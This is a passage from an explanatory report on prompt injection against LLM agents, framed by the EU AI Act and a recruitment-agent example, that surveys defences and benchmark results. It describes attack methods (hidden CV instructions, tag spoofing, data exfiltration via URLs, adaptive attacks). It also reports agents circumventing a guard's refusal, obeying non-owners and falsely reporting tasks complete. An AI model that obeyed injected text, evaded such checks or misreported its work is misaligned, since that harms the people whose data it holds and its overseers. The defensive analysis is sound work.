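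This reading is somewhat strained, because the reference to third parties in paragraph 5 would add little if paragraph 1 already covered every attacker. Nolte and colleagues themselves see a conflict between the two laws, since the Cybersecurity Act includes accidental threats and the AI Act treats those as a robustness issue. An authority that wanted to fine a firm over an insider attack would have a stronger case under the risk management duty in Article 9.

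The Act's wording covers a narrower range of adversaries than security specialists usually consider. *Knowledge-Augmented Reasoning for EUAIA Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs*, for example, counts as adversaries curious users who test a language model's limits and even harmless users whose requests happen to produce harmful output.

Some cases that look like insider attacks are easier. A criminal who logs in with a recruiter's stolen password is an unauthorised third party, even though the agent cannot tell the criminal from the recruiter. So is an applicant who manipulates the agent during a screening chat, a task that Nannini and colleagues list for recruitment agents. But if the supermarket's management orders the agent to do harm, the deployer is deliberately misusing it, and Article 15(5) offers little protection against that.

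### What counts as appropriate without a complete defence

Paragraph 5 sets two standards that are hard to reconcile. High-risk systems "shall be resilient" against attacks, which sounds absolute, but the technical solutions need only be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires systems to be only "as resilient as possible". Lawmakers added that qualification during the negotiations, since *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* quotes a draft that simply required resilience to errors. Paragraph 5 has no such qualification, so a strict reader could conclude that an agent does not comply if hidden text can still redirect it, however hard its provider tried to prevent this.

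Other parts of the Act suggest that Article 15 probably does not require a complete defence against injection. No such defence exists, so on the strict reading no firm could lawfully sell a high-risk agent that reads text from strangers. But under Article 8, providers must meet the requirements in light of the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, and Article 9(5) allows some risk to remain if it is acceptable.

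A firm that cannot make the model reliable can still limit what the agent is able to do, so the state of the art is not a general excuse. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual stages of automated screening. The software extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, converts it into numerical form, scores the applicants and produces a shortlist, and a recruiter makes the final decision. None of these stages requires an agent that can e-mail applicants' files to any address. A firm that adds this ability creates a risk that screening does not involve, and it would struggle to call the result appropriate unless it had restricted the e-mail tool.

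Nannini and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by reasoning from the Act's requirements. They argue that any technical standard that puts the cybersecurity duty into practice for systems with tools has to address how the system's architecture manages permissions. They also accept that some agents cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements, such as a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts during use in ways that nobody can trace. They do not say the same of every agent that is open to injection.

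Manipulated rankings are harder to deal with than stolen files. The agent has to read a CV to rank it, so the firm cannot remove this route of attack. The firm can compare the extracted text with what a person would see on the page, or flag sudden jumps in an applicant's score, but some doctored CVs will probably get through.

No single success rate can define what is acceptable, because some successful attacks do more harm than others. Suppose the supermarket receives 20,000 applications a year, one in a thousand contains hidden instructions, and the agent obeys 5% of these. That makes about one successful attack a year. Many people would accept that risk if the result were an undeserved interview, but few would if it were the theft of every applicant's file. The phrase "the circumstances and the risks" allows for this difference, but the firm has to judge where the limit lies.

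The Act gives little guidance on measurement. Article 15(2) tells the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but covers cybersecurity only if it falls under "any other relevant performance metrics". *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) finds the robustness provisions insufficiently specified and describes major uncertainty about how much detail technical standards will add. Nolte and colleagues note that the Commission must also publish guidelines on applying Article 15. Until more concrete guidance exists, a firm can show that it took reasonable steps but cannot know whether they were enough.

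### Accidents and foreseeable misuse

Text can redirect an agent even when nobody is attacking it. A security consultant applying for a job in the supermarket's IT department might quote a malicious instruction in her CV as an example of her work, and the agent might follow it. This is a matter of robustness under Article 15(4), which requires the firm to take technical and organisational measures against errors, faults and inconsistencies, particularly those that arise from interaction with people or other systems.

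Gardhouse and colleagues consider robustness the Article 15 performance requirement best suited to agents, because it concerns stable behaviour under changing conditions. They suggest that it could oblige providers to guard against failures among several agents, such as the recruitment agent and the one that drafts contracts. They object that the robustness paragraph mainly addresses technical faults and recommends backups and fail-safe plans. A backup would do little against the sentence in the consultant's CV, since a second language model might well follow it too. A fail-safe that halts the agent before it writes to an unknown address would help, whether the sentence was an accident or an attack.

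Paragraph 4 requires providers of systems that continue to learn after sale to reduce the risk that biased outputs become the input for later decisions. This rule might apply to an agent that saves notes about applicants and consults them in the next session, but it is unclear whether keeping notes counts as learning. Since the rule is about bias, it would not cover every false note that an attacker plants.

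Article 9 is broader. It requires a risk management system throughout the agent's life, and Article 9(2)(b) requires the provider to assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. Article 3(13) defines this as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The definition does not distinguish between insiders and third parties, so it can cover the prying recruiter. Hidden text in CVs is also plainly foreseeable, since applicants already use it.

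Article 9(3) limits the duty to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through development, design or adequate technical information. This includes prompt injection, because providers can mitigate the risk even though no design eliminates it. For example, restricting the e-mail tool reduces the harm a hijacked agent can do, even if the model remains vulnerable to injection.

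The limit matters more for risks that arise only after the sale. If the supermarket later connects the agent to its payroll system, the software firm may have had no reasonable way to prepare for that. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 9 does not adequately address harms that emerge from real-world interactions and that the provider did not foresee. This objection is stronger than their complaint about the list of attacks, because the Act's text narrows the duty here. The objection applies less to injection through documents, which is now among the best-known weaknesses of agents.

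### What the supermarket learns and what its staff can see

The software firm also has to give the supermarket information in the instructions for use. Article 15(3) requires only levels of accuracy, but Article 13(3)(b) adds the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the supermarket can expect, along with known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect them. For the recruitment agent, a useful statement would give the share of doctored CVs that redirected it in tests and list the tools connected at the time. The supermarket could not use a phrase like "industry-standard security" to judge whether it is safe to connect the mailbox.

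The firm may not know enough to write a good statement. Punzi and colleagues, whose team includes staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, worked through Articles 9 to 15 for a recruitment system built on another company's general-purpose model. They chose this arrangement as a stress test because model makers may keep technical details secret and even openly available models are hard to inspect. The provider of the finished system must still meet the high-risk requirements, but it may be unable to get the evidence it needs from the model's maker. According to Punzi and colleagues, this lack of information then makes it harder for the deployer to oversee the system.

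Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that people can understand its limits, monitor it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In the screening process that Punzi and colleagues describe, people come in at the end, when a recruiter reviews the shortlist and decides whom to hire. A recruiter at that stage might notice that an unqualified applicant has come first, but would not notice that the agent had earlier e-mailed every applicant's files to a stranger.

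The people in charge of an agent would need to see its actions while they can still stop them, rather than only review the final result. For instance, the agent could request approval before any file leaves the company. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. An agent that asks for permission at every step saves little work, but Article 14 does not require this, and the firm can reserve approval for the few actions that would do serious harm.

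### The deployer's duty to follow the instructions

The supermarket has far fewer duties. Under Article 26(1), it must take appropriate technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the agent according to the provider's instructions. Article 15(4) requires organisational measures from providers too, but the cybersecurity paragraph refers only to technical solutions. Gardhouse and colleagues see the mention of organisational measures in Article 26(1) as a difference from the provider's obligations, which is true of the cybersecurity paragraph but not of Article 15(4).

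What a deployer must do under Article 26(1) depends on the software firm's instructions. If the firm instructs customers to connect only a mailbox that cannot send messages outside the company, a supermarket that connects an unrestricted one breaches Article 26(1). The supermarket can make the same dangerous choice without breaching it if the instructions do not mention mailboxes. The Act also requires deployers to monitor high-risk systems and keep logs, which may help investigate a theft but will not necessarily prevent it.

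Gardhouse and colleagues find this light treatment concerning because the deployer, which decides what tools and permissions an agent gets, may be best able to control it in use. They add that nothing obliges deployers to anticipate new ways in which someone might hijack or repurpose an agent.

The arrangement gives the software firm a reason to write long, cautious instructions, so that any successful attack looks like the customer's fault. Article 9(5) partly prevents this by requiring the provider to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, as well as to give deployers information. A warning that CVs may contain hidden instructions would not excuse the firm for selling an agent that can send every applicant's file to a stranger.

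## Training and filtering the model against injected instructions

The software firm can try to stop a doctored CV from influencing the model, or stop the agent just before it acts on the hidden instruction. It can mark outside text, filter it, and check the agent's actions one by one. Training the model to give outside text less authority is usually up to the model provider, because the firm licenses a finished model. All of these defences depend on a model judging text correctly, so they make hijacking less likely but don't rule it out.

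### Training the model to rank its sources

Model providers want a model to follow the developer's standing instructions first and the user's requests second, and to treat text from tools only as information. Specialists call this ranking the instruction hierarchy.

To train a model to ignore injected instructions, a provider needs examples in which instructions from different sources conflict. The input might be an employee's request for a shortlist, followed by a CV containing a hidden instruction to e-mail the other applicants' files. The desired output is the agent's correct next step, such as opening another CV. Training adjusts the model's numerical parameters to make this output more likely and sending the e-mail less likely.

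People cannot write enough examples to cover every trick, so OpenAI has automated part of the work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which the company uses to train its models to resist malicious instructions while still completing legitimate tasks. (A system card is a laboratory's report on a model and its safety tests.)

Training can fail when an attack differs too much from the training examples. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks typed directly into the chat rarely succeeded against GPT-5.6, but attacks that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded more often. A doctored CV would reach an agent in this second way.

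Training can also make a model too cautious. A model that ignores every instruction in outside text is safe but not very useful, because some of those instructions are legitimate. For example, a portfolio site may tell visitors to open a second page for the full list of projects. *StepGuard* (2026) uses the AgentDyn benchmark, which includes helpful third-party instructions, so a defence loses points if it blocks them.

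### Marking untrusted text

The software around the model marks the CV by putting it between two tags and adding the usual warning to treat it as data. Microsoft uses a technique of this kind called spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

If the tags are always the same, an applicant can write a closing tag in the middle of her CV, and the rest will appear to come from outside the marked area. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Prompting Guidance For Claude Opus 5.5*, reports advice to put a random identifier in the tags and to explain the tags in the system's instructions. The applicant cannot guess an identifier that the software chooses after she has submitted her CV. But an attacker who sees a tag can copy it, so the method is only one layer of protection. The model may also obey the text inside the tags, as with Barach's fence.

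Marking is harder when users paste text themselves. If a recruiter copies a CV into the chat window, the software cannot easily distinguish her words from the CV's. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists pasted text in user messages among the areas where Opus 5.5 behaves differently from its predecessor, Opus 5.

### Filtering what goes in and what comes out

An input classifier is a separate model that reads outside text before the agent acts on it. It scores how likely the text is to contain an attack, and the software removes or flags anything above a chosen threshold. The classifier misses attacks that look like ordinary text, including most false facts. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless documents.

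Wrongly flagging innocent documents is a serious problem when attacks are rare. In the earlier example, 20 of the supermarket's 20,000 applications a year contained hidden instructions. If the classifier caught 95% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would find 19 doctored CVs and flag about 200 honest ones. If the firm automatically rejected every flagged CV, more than nine in ten of the rejected applicants would have done nothing wrong, possibly including the security consultant who quotes an attack as an example of her work.

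An output classifier checks what the agent has written before anyone receives it. For instance, it could stop a message that contains dates of birth. An attacker can get around it by having the model encode the data or send it by a route that the classifier does not scan. In the Antigravity demonstration, the stolen data was sent out inside a web address.

### Checking proposed actions

A guard, usually another model, also checks proposed tool calls before the software runs them. It receives the call, and often the user's request and the earlier steps, then allows the call, blocks it or refers it to a person. In the recruitment example, the guard would compare an employee's request for a shortlist with a call that e-mails hundreds of files to a stranger. The call is easy to recognise as wrong even if the CV's wording misled the first model.

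Anthropic introduced such a classifier for coding agents alongside Opus 5.5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review, in which a second model judges certain commands that would run outside a restricted environment.

Guards have trouble detecting harmful actions that look normal. Rejecting applications is part of a recruitment agent's job, so if injected text makes the agent reject the attacker's rival, a guard can't detect the harm without information about why the agent did it. If the guard reads the agent's earlier steps, it also reads the injected text, which may mislead the guard too.

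An agent may also try to get past a guard that has stopped it. OpenAI tested what its models do after Auto-review refuses an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to circumvent the refusal in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, mostly by retrying a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The test involved no attacker, but a hijacked agent would face the same refusal and might react the same way.

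### Early benchmarks and adaptive attacks

The usual measure of these defences is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. This rate depends heavily on who attacks and how.

Debenedetti and colleagues' *AgentDojo* (2024) gave researchers an early shared test with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how it works. The agent operates in a simulated office, bank, travel service or Slack workspace. Each test pairs an ordinary request, such as summarising unread e-mails, with an attacker's goal, such as sending calendar entries to an outside server. The attacker's text appears where a stranger's text normally would, for example in the body of an e-mail. A program, rather than another language model, then scores the result by checking whether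 the calendar entries were sent.

AgentDojo describes the attacks and defences in its first version as relatively simple. Testing against a fixed set of simple attacks can show that a defence is bad, but a defence that does well may only be recognising those particular attacks.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public competition that produced much more varied attacks. It offered prize money to people who could make AI agents break their rules on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents in 44 scenarios, and could adjust their attacks after seeing how an agent responded. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded. That is only about 3%, but nearly all the agents broke most of the rules under test within 10 to 100 attempts. Not all of the attacks were indirect. In one example, the user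 of a medical assistant persuades it to disclose another patient's records, which is more like the case of the prying recruiter than that of a doctored CV.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they target. An automated attacker of this kind tries many versions of an injection, measures how close each comes to success, and builds the next versions from the best ones. The researchers also used human attackers. Attack success rates exceeded 90% against most of the defences, although the original papers on most of the 12 had reported rates near zero.

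These were mainly academic defences, so the 90% figure does not apply to the commercial models of 2026. The gap between the two sets of results matters more, because it means a near-zero success rate for old attacks is weak evidence of security. Anthropic cites the paper for this reason and now runs adaptive tests alongside its fixed ones.

### Results from 2026

The most detailed recent figures come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July 2026. Anthropic tested the model in three settings. The results below are for Opus 5 with extended thinking, which means it wrote out its reasoning before acting.

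| Setting | Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Success without extra safeguards | Success with extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Automated, tuned on earlier models | 200 | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 of 40 scenarios |
| Operating a computer's graphical interface | Automated, tuned on the test scenarios | 200 | 0.54% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios | 0.25% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios |
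| Using a web browser | Professional red-teamers (people paid to find weaknesses) | 10 | 3.70% of attempts, 11 of 129 scenarios | None of 129 scenarios |

In the first two settings, the extra safeguards were input filters that inspect tool results. In the browser, Anthropic combined these filters with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. It sells this combination as "auto mode".

The tests differ in how well the attacker knew its target. In the coding test, Anthropic tuned the attacker on earlier models and then used it on Opus 5, so attacks tuned on Opus 5 might do better. Anthropic also calls the browser test adaptive, but the test environments already contain the attacks, so it is unclear how far the red-teamers adjusted them to Opus 5. However, Anthropic points out that its automated attackers have advantages real ones usually lack, because they can practise on the exact scenario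 and make many attempts without anyone noticing.

The zero in the browser test, which prompted The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, applies only with auto mode switched on. A software firm that builds its own agent on Opus 5 does not automatically get auto mode, so unless it adds comparable filters, the 3.70% is the more relevant figure. Even with auto mode, zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios would be statistically compatible with attacks succeeding in about 2% of scenarios.

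Anthropic also ran a fixed benchmark that Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes and several AI companies. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked against several models. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI reports that, with safeguards enabled, attacks on GPT-6 Astra succeeded within 15 attempts in 8.5% of cases on a Gray Swan benchmark. This rate is about four times that of Opus 5, but the two are not directly comparable because OpenAI used a different set of 1,810 attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.0% on that set, compared with 20.0% on the other. OpenAI also reports that the share of GPT-Red's indirect attacks its models resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. This result is hard to interpret because OpenAI also used the GPT-Red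 approach to train the model.

OpenAI also tested its models on a simulated message board with posts urging them to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed such instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none, although OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour.

The figures for newer Anthropic models are less complete. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, states that the model performed similarly to Opus 5 or better on every reported injection test. It also warns that the model is more likely than previous ones to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the smaller Haiku 5.5 resisted adaptive attacks in coding and computer use nearly as well as Anthropic's best models.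 Haiku 5.5 did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the separate Gray Swan benchmark, mainly when operating a graphical interface.

A model's resistance to injected instructions in one setting does not reliably predict its resistance in another. Coding attacks succeeded against Claude Mythos 5 0.45% of the time, while browser attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time when the model had no extra safeguards. An agent provider who read only the coding result would greatly underestimate the risk to a browser agent built on this model.

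Laboratories also choose which settings to report. VentureBeat criticised OpenAI for reporting only one setting in its card for GPT-5.5, tested with attacks the company already knew. Independent comparisons can help. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) runs 13 models from six providers through the same AgentDojo tasks to test whether security comparisons between models still hold when conditions change. But AgentDojo is public, so providers can train their models on similar cases.

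### Why repeated attempts matter

An attacker usually needs to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

A success rate of 1% per attempt therefore becomes about 10% over ten attempts and 63% over 100.

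Repeated injection attempts are not independent in practice. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for this older model of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be about 38% for ten and over 99% for 100.

The formula predicts too much because it uses a single average for scenarios that differ widely. Suppose an attack works 2% of the time in half of all scenarios and never in the other half. The average is 1%, but after 100 attempts an attacker will have succeeded in only about 43% of scenarios, because repetition doesn't help in the other half. The test of Opus 5 on graphical interfaces is an extreme case. It included 14 scenarios with 200 attempts each. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario, where about one in thirteen attempts worked.

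An attacker who learns from each failure can improve the next attempt, so the success rate of first attempts may understate the danger. A report that gives only the average success rate per attempt therefore leaves out much of what a buyer needs to know. The number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded is at least as informative.

Filters do not always reduce successful attacks by much. VentureBeat reports that single attempts against an Opus 4.6 agent operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and in 57.1% with them. All 200 attempts against the same model failed in a restricted coding environment.

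### How much security a low rate provides

Training has made successful attacks rarer. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the attack success rate without extra safeguards fell from 7.03% to 0.56% in Anthropic's coding test and from 31.5% to 3.70% in the browser. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully". Anthropic has a commercial interest in saying so, but the improvement also appears on the benchmark that Gray Swan built with outside institutes.

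Rates this low would be a real help against ordinary applicants. Single attempts against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on the Gray Swan benchmark. At that rate, if the supermarket received 20 doctored CVs a year, the agent would follow the hidden instructions in one about every 25 years. Most job seekers who hide text in a CV will not spend weeks testing variants, and many criminals will look for an easier target.

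An attacker who submits 100 applications under invented names has better odds, with about an 18% chance of succeeding by the formula. Anthropic's argument that repeated attempts increase the risk of detection applies only if the attempts all reach the same victim. If the software firm sells its agent to anyone, an attacker could buy a copy, test CVs on it in private, and send the supermarket only one that works. The attacker could then send the same CV to every other employer that uses the agent. Gray Swan's selection of attacks that work against several models suggests that even switching to another model might not stop the attack.

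Laboratories do not claim to have a complete defence. PYMNTS describes an earlier Anthropic result, a 1% attack success rate against an adaptive attacker, as a "meaningful risk", and OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. A low attack success rate is a good reason to choose one model over another, but the recruitment agent's e-mail account should still be restricted.

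## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Restricting the recruitment agent's e-mail account is one of several safeguards that do not depend on the model recognising an attack, because a person or ordinary software outside the model enforces them. Most of these safeguards make the agent less useful, so a firm has to decide how much usefulness to give up.

### Permissions in the tool interface

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task needs. The software firm could try to do this by adding "do not e-mail applicants' files" to the agent's standing instructions. But the model receives both that instruction and the doctored CV as text, and may follow either. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a similar instruction, "do not delete files", is not a security control, because an injection or the model's own unexpected behaviour can override it.

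One proposal is to limit the agent through its tool interface, the set of functions that the software offers to the model. An agent that summarises e-mail would have a function for reading the inbox but none for sending or deleting messages. If a hijacked model calls a sending function, the software has nothing to run. OpenAI similarly advises businesses that authorisation controls must keep working when an agent is mistaken or misaligned.

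A firm can also restrict how the agent uses a tool. The Spanish data protection authority's guidance, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (AEPD, 2026), recommends rigid formats for the data an agent passes to its tools. The recruitment agent's invitation tool could accept only an applicant number and a time slot, then take the address from the company's records and the wording from a template. A hijacked model could still invite the wrong person, but it would have no field for entering another applicant's date of birth.

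Tools that run code are the hardest to restrict because a single one can do almost anything. In a study cited by Nannini and colleagues, Shapira and colleagues attacked working agents that had e-mail, memory and command-line access. The agents obeyed people who did not own them, carried out destructive commands and in some cases let outsiders take over part of the system.

Nannini and colleagues also report that existing defences do not stop an agent from doing harm with permissions it legitimately holds. They present enforcement outside the model as the solution, but narrowing the agent's permissions solves only part of the problem. For example, a hijacked agent that is allowed to reject applications can reject one from the attacker's rival, and removing that permission would prevent the agent from doing part of its job.

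### Identities, credentials and isolated execution

A single company agent may hold credentials, such as passwords and access keys, for the customer database, e-mail, cloud servers and payments. Nannini and colleagues recommend giving each agent its own managed identity and issuing each credential only for the action the agent is about to perform. If a recruitment agent instead used an employee's account, the logs might not show whether the employee or the agent had sent a message.

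The AEPD likewise recommends permissions that expire, and advises against letting agents pass privileges to each other outside predefined processes. These measures would have helped in the GitHub example described earlier, where a coding assistant's access token reached a weaker agent, because an expired token no longer works. They help less when an agent is hijacked mid-task. If the recruitment agent normally sends e-mail, it would request a credential to do so and get it.

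Isolated execution, or sandboxing, means running the agent or its tools in a closed environment, such as a small virtual machine with an approved list of commands and little or no network access. If an attacker's script runs there, it can damage only what is inside, unless it breaks out as the script in the Auto-GPT case did. Isolation also protects the other safeguards. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that an agent able to write code may contact a service directly instead of using the supervised tool. For example, it could bypass the limits on a restricted e-mail function by writing its own.

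The AEPD also suggests circuit breakers, which stop an agent automatically when it gets stuck in a loop or opens data in bulk. For example, a circuit breaker could stop a recruitment agent that tries to open 5,000 files when it only has to rank 30 applicants.

### Limits on outgoing data

Willison (2025) observes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that companies usually fix a reported data theft by closing the route through which the data left. But data can leave by many routes, including web addresses, images and links that the user clicks.

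Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a travel assistant that may open web addresses returned by a trusted source but never ones it has written itself, because a hijacked model could include the user's passport number in the address. This restriction would have blocked the last step of the Antigravity demonstration.

Lists of approved websites offer limited protection because an approved domain can also let strangers collect data, as happened in the Antigravity and Superhuman cases. A list of permitted recipients is safer, and the recruitment agent's list could be limited to each applicant's registered address and the supermarket's own staff. The AEPD suggests requiring an express action by the user for transfers to third parties or mass transfers of data.

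### Confirmation by a person

A company cannot take back an e-mail or, in many cases, a payment. Nannini and colleagues argue that when such actions pose an unacceptable risk because they are irreversible, checking them afterwards is not enough, and the agent must get approval first. The AEPD also suggests requiring approval for high-impact decisions, unusual behaviour such as opening a database unrelated to the task, and anything above a limit the user has set.

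The protection that human approval provides depends on exactly what the person approves. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares two simple agents that read an e-mail, wait for the user to approve a reply, and then send it. In one, approval permits the next message, whatever it contains, so a hijacked model can use that permission to send private data just before the planned reply. The monitor, a program that allows or denies each tool call, then blocks the reply the user wanted because the approval has been used up.

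The other agent asks the user to approve the exact content of the call, so a hijacked model can send only the approved reply. Dongol finds that this design still has a small leak. If the private data happens to be identical to the reply, the message goes out one step early, and an attacker who can time the messages learns that the two match. Few companies need to worry about this leak, but a company could easily make the mistake of approving a tool in general rather than the exact content of each call.

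Frequent approval requests also wear people down. If the recruitment agent sends two messages for each of the supermarket's 20,000 applications a year, and a person must approve every message, there will be about 160 requests per working day. Someone who has approved thousands of harmless messages will probably approve the harmful one too. Meta lists blind confirmation by users among the ways its own framework can fail. Kaptein and colleagues warn that approval can become a "rubber stamp", and that an attacker can lead an agent to the point of approval through steps that each look innocent. Their paper is conceptual and does not measure how often reviewers miss an attack.

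The AEPD says an effective reviewer needs authority to change the outcome, training, independence from pressure, and enough information and time for every decision. It suggests that two people check decisions with serious effects on people. The software firm can make this level of review realistic by asking for approval only when a message has an attachment or goes to an unknown address. The approval screen should show the recipient and attachments from the tool call itself, not the agent's description of them, because Shapira and colleagues found agents that reported tasks as complete when the system's state showed they weren't.

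Nannini and colleagues propose that an agent waiting for approval hold back only the steps that depend on the pending action. It could keep ranking applicants, for example, while a recruiter decides whether to approve one message. This would make people less tempted to switch approval off. Nannini and colleagues also cite the legal scholar Fink's warning that a human overseer can become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures that nobody in that position could have prevented.

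### Separating the plan from untrusted data

An agent is easier to protect if outside text cannot influence which steps it takes. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, builds on an earlier idea of Willison's, the dual-LLM pattern. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains the pattern as a division of work between a privileged model, which plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads the text but cannot call tools. A recruitment agent built like CaMeL would work roughly as follows:

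1. An employee asks for a shortlist of ten and invitations to interview. The privileged model sees this request and the tool list, but no CVs, and writes a short program for the task.
2. Ordinary software runs the program line by line. When the program needs something from a CV, the software gives that CV to the quarantined model, which returns a value, such as the applicant's years of experience.
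3. The software tags each value with its origin and with the people who may receive it. The tags stay with the data when the program copies or combines it.
4. Before every tool call, the software compares the tags with a policy for that tool, and blocks the call if the policy forbids it.

The hidden order to send everyone's files now reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot send anything. The order may still corrupt a value that the model returns. For example, the model might return the attacker's address as the applicant's contact address, and the program would then send an invitation there. But if the program tried to attach another applicant's file, the policy would block the message because the address is not among that file's permitted recipients.

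This protection rules out an attack instead of making it less likely to succeed. However an attacker words the CV, it cannot add a step to the program, because the privileged model never reads it. The data is protected less firmly, since, as *SPA* (2026) notes, CaMeL's guarantee depends on people having written a correct and complete policy for each tool. If the firm forgets that calendar invitations have a free-text field, data can leave through that field.

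FIDES, a related system, labels all content by trustworthiness and confidentiality. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, the designers of FIDES deliberately left one kind of leak untracked. For example, if a program sends a message only when an applicant has a criminal record, the message's arrival reveals the secret even if its text contains nothing sensitive. FIDES can also optionally let answers from a short list, such as yes or no, pass a policy because they give an attacker little influence. The designers kept this option off in their own evaluation.

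*The LLMbda Calculus* reports that both systems performed well on the AgentDojo benchmark. They reduce task completion mainly when the next step depends on what the agent reads. For example, if a portfolio site tells visitors to open a second page, a program written beforehand may not include that step. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes more generally that following web links and learning to use an unfamiliar tool both involve acting on instructions found in data. It predicts that a strict separation would stop many injections but not solve the problem, and leaves open whether anyone can build a model that provably maintains the separation. CaMeL does not need such a model because it enforces the separation in the software around two models.

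Dongol's work extends the proofs by comparing an agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent counts as secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it about the user's data that the reference agent would not also reveal. An assistant meant to send the user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting can pass this test even if an injection causes it to send the calendar. It fails if the injection makes it include a password reset code.

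Dongol proves that a simple measure called a fence makes every such agent secure in this sense. By the time the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor has permanently withdrawn every tool that an injection could call. The proof covers attackers who see the content and order of outgoing messages but not their timing. It assumes that trusted software fixes the plan beforehand, that every call passes through the monitor, and that each injection causes a single call. It also excludes models if secret data or the monitor's responses affect when they obey an injection.

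Restricting an agent's tools can also block its legitimate work. If the recruitment agent loses its e-mail tool when it opens the first CV, it cannot invite anyone afterwards. As Dongol points out, a monitor that denied every call would count as secure. A firm therefore has to test separately whether the agent still does its job.

The proof also does not cover several attacks described earlier, including deceptive tool descriptions, instructions that spread between agents, and hijacking that leaks no data. It does not apply to agents whose model chooses each call as it goes, the common loop described at the start, because they have no fixed plan.

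CaMeL also leaves rankings open to manipulation. A quarantined model may give a CV too high a score because of invented qualifications, and that score is still a valid value. The firm can limit the damage by having the model read one CV at a time. An applicant could then raise only her own score, whereas in a joint comparison her hidden text might also lower other applicants' scores.

### Rules over sequences of actions

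Permissions usually apply to one action at a time. The recruitment agent's job includes opening applicants' files and sending e-mail, but if it opens the files and then sends an e-mail, it may be stealing their data. Kaptein and colleagues therefore propose rules that apply to the agent's path, meaning everything it has done so far in a task.

In their design, a program called a policy engine examines each proposed action before it happens. Each rule takes into account the agent's identity, its path, the proposed action and a shared record of what other agents have done. It then gives a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the action breaks the rule. If the rules give *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*n*</sub>, the engine combines them into one score:

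1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − *p*<sub>*n*</sub>)

Depending on the score, the engine allows the action, pauses it (to ask a person, for instance), or blocks it and ends the task. One example rule blocks any external action by a high-risk agent unless its path includes a human approval. Another prevents agents from combining two particular sets of data, even if different agents opened them. A third scores outgoing messages by the most sensitive data opened so far. If applicants' files have a sensitivity of 8 out of 10, every message the recruitment agent sends after opening one scores 0.8.

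That last rule is useful but crude. It assigns 0.8 to both a harmless interview invitation and a message containing every applicant's file, because it depends on what the agent has opened, not on what the message contains. A design like CaMeL can distinguish the two because it tracks individual values. The advantage of path rules is that a firm can add them to an agent whose model chooses its steps as it goes.

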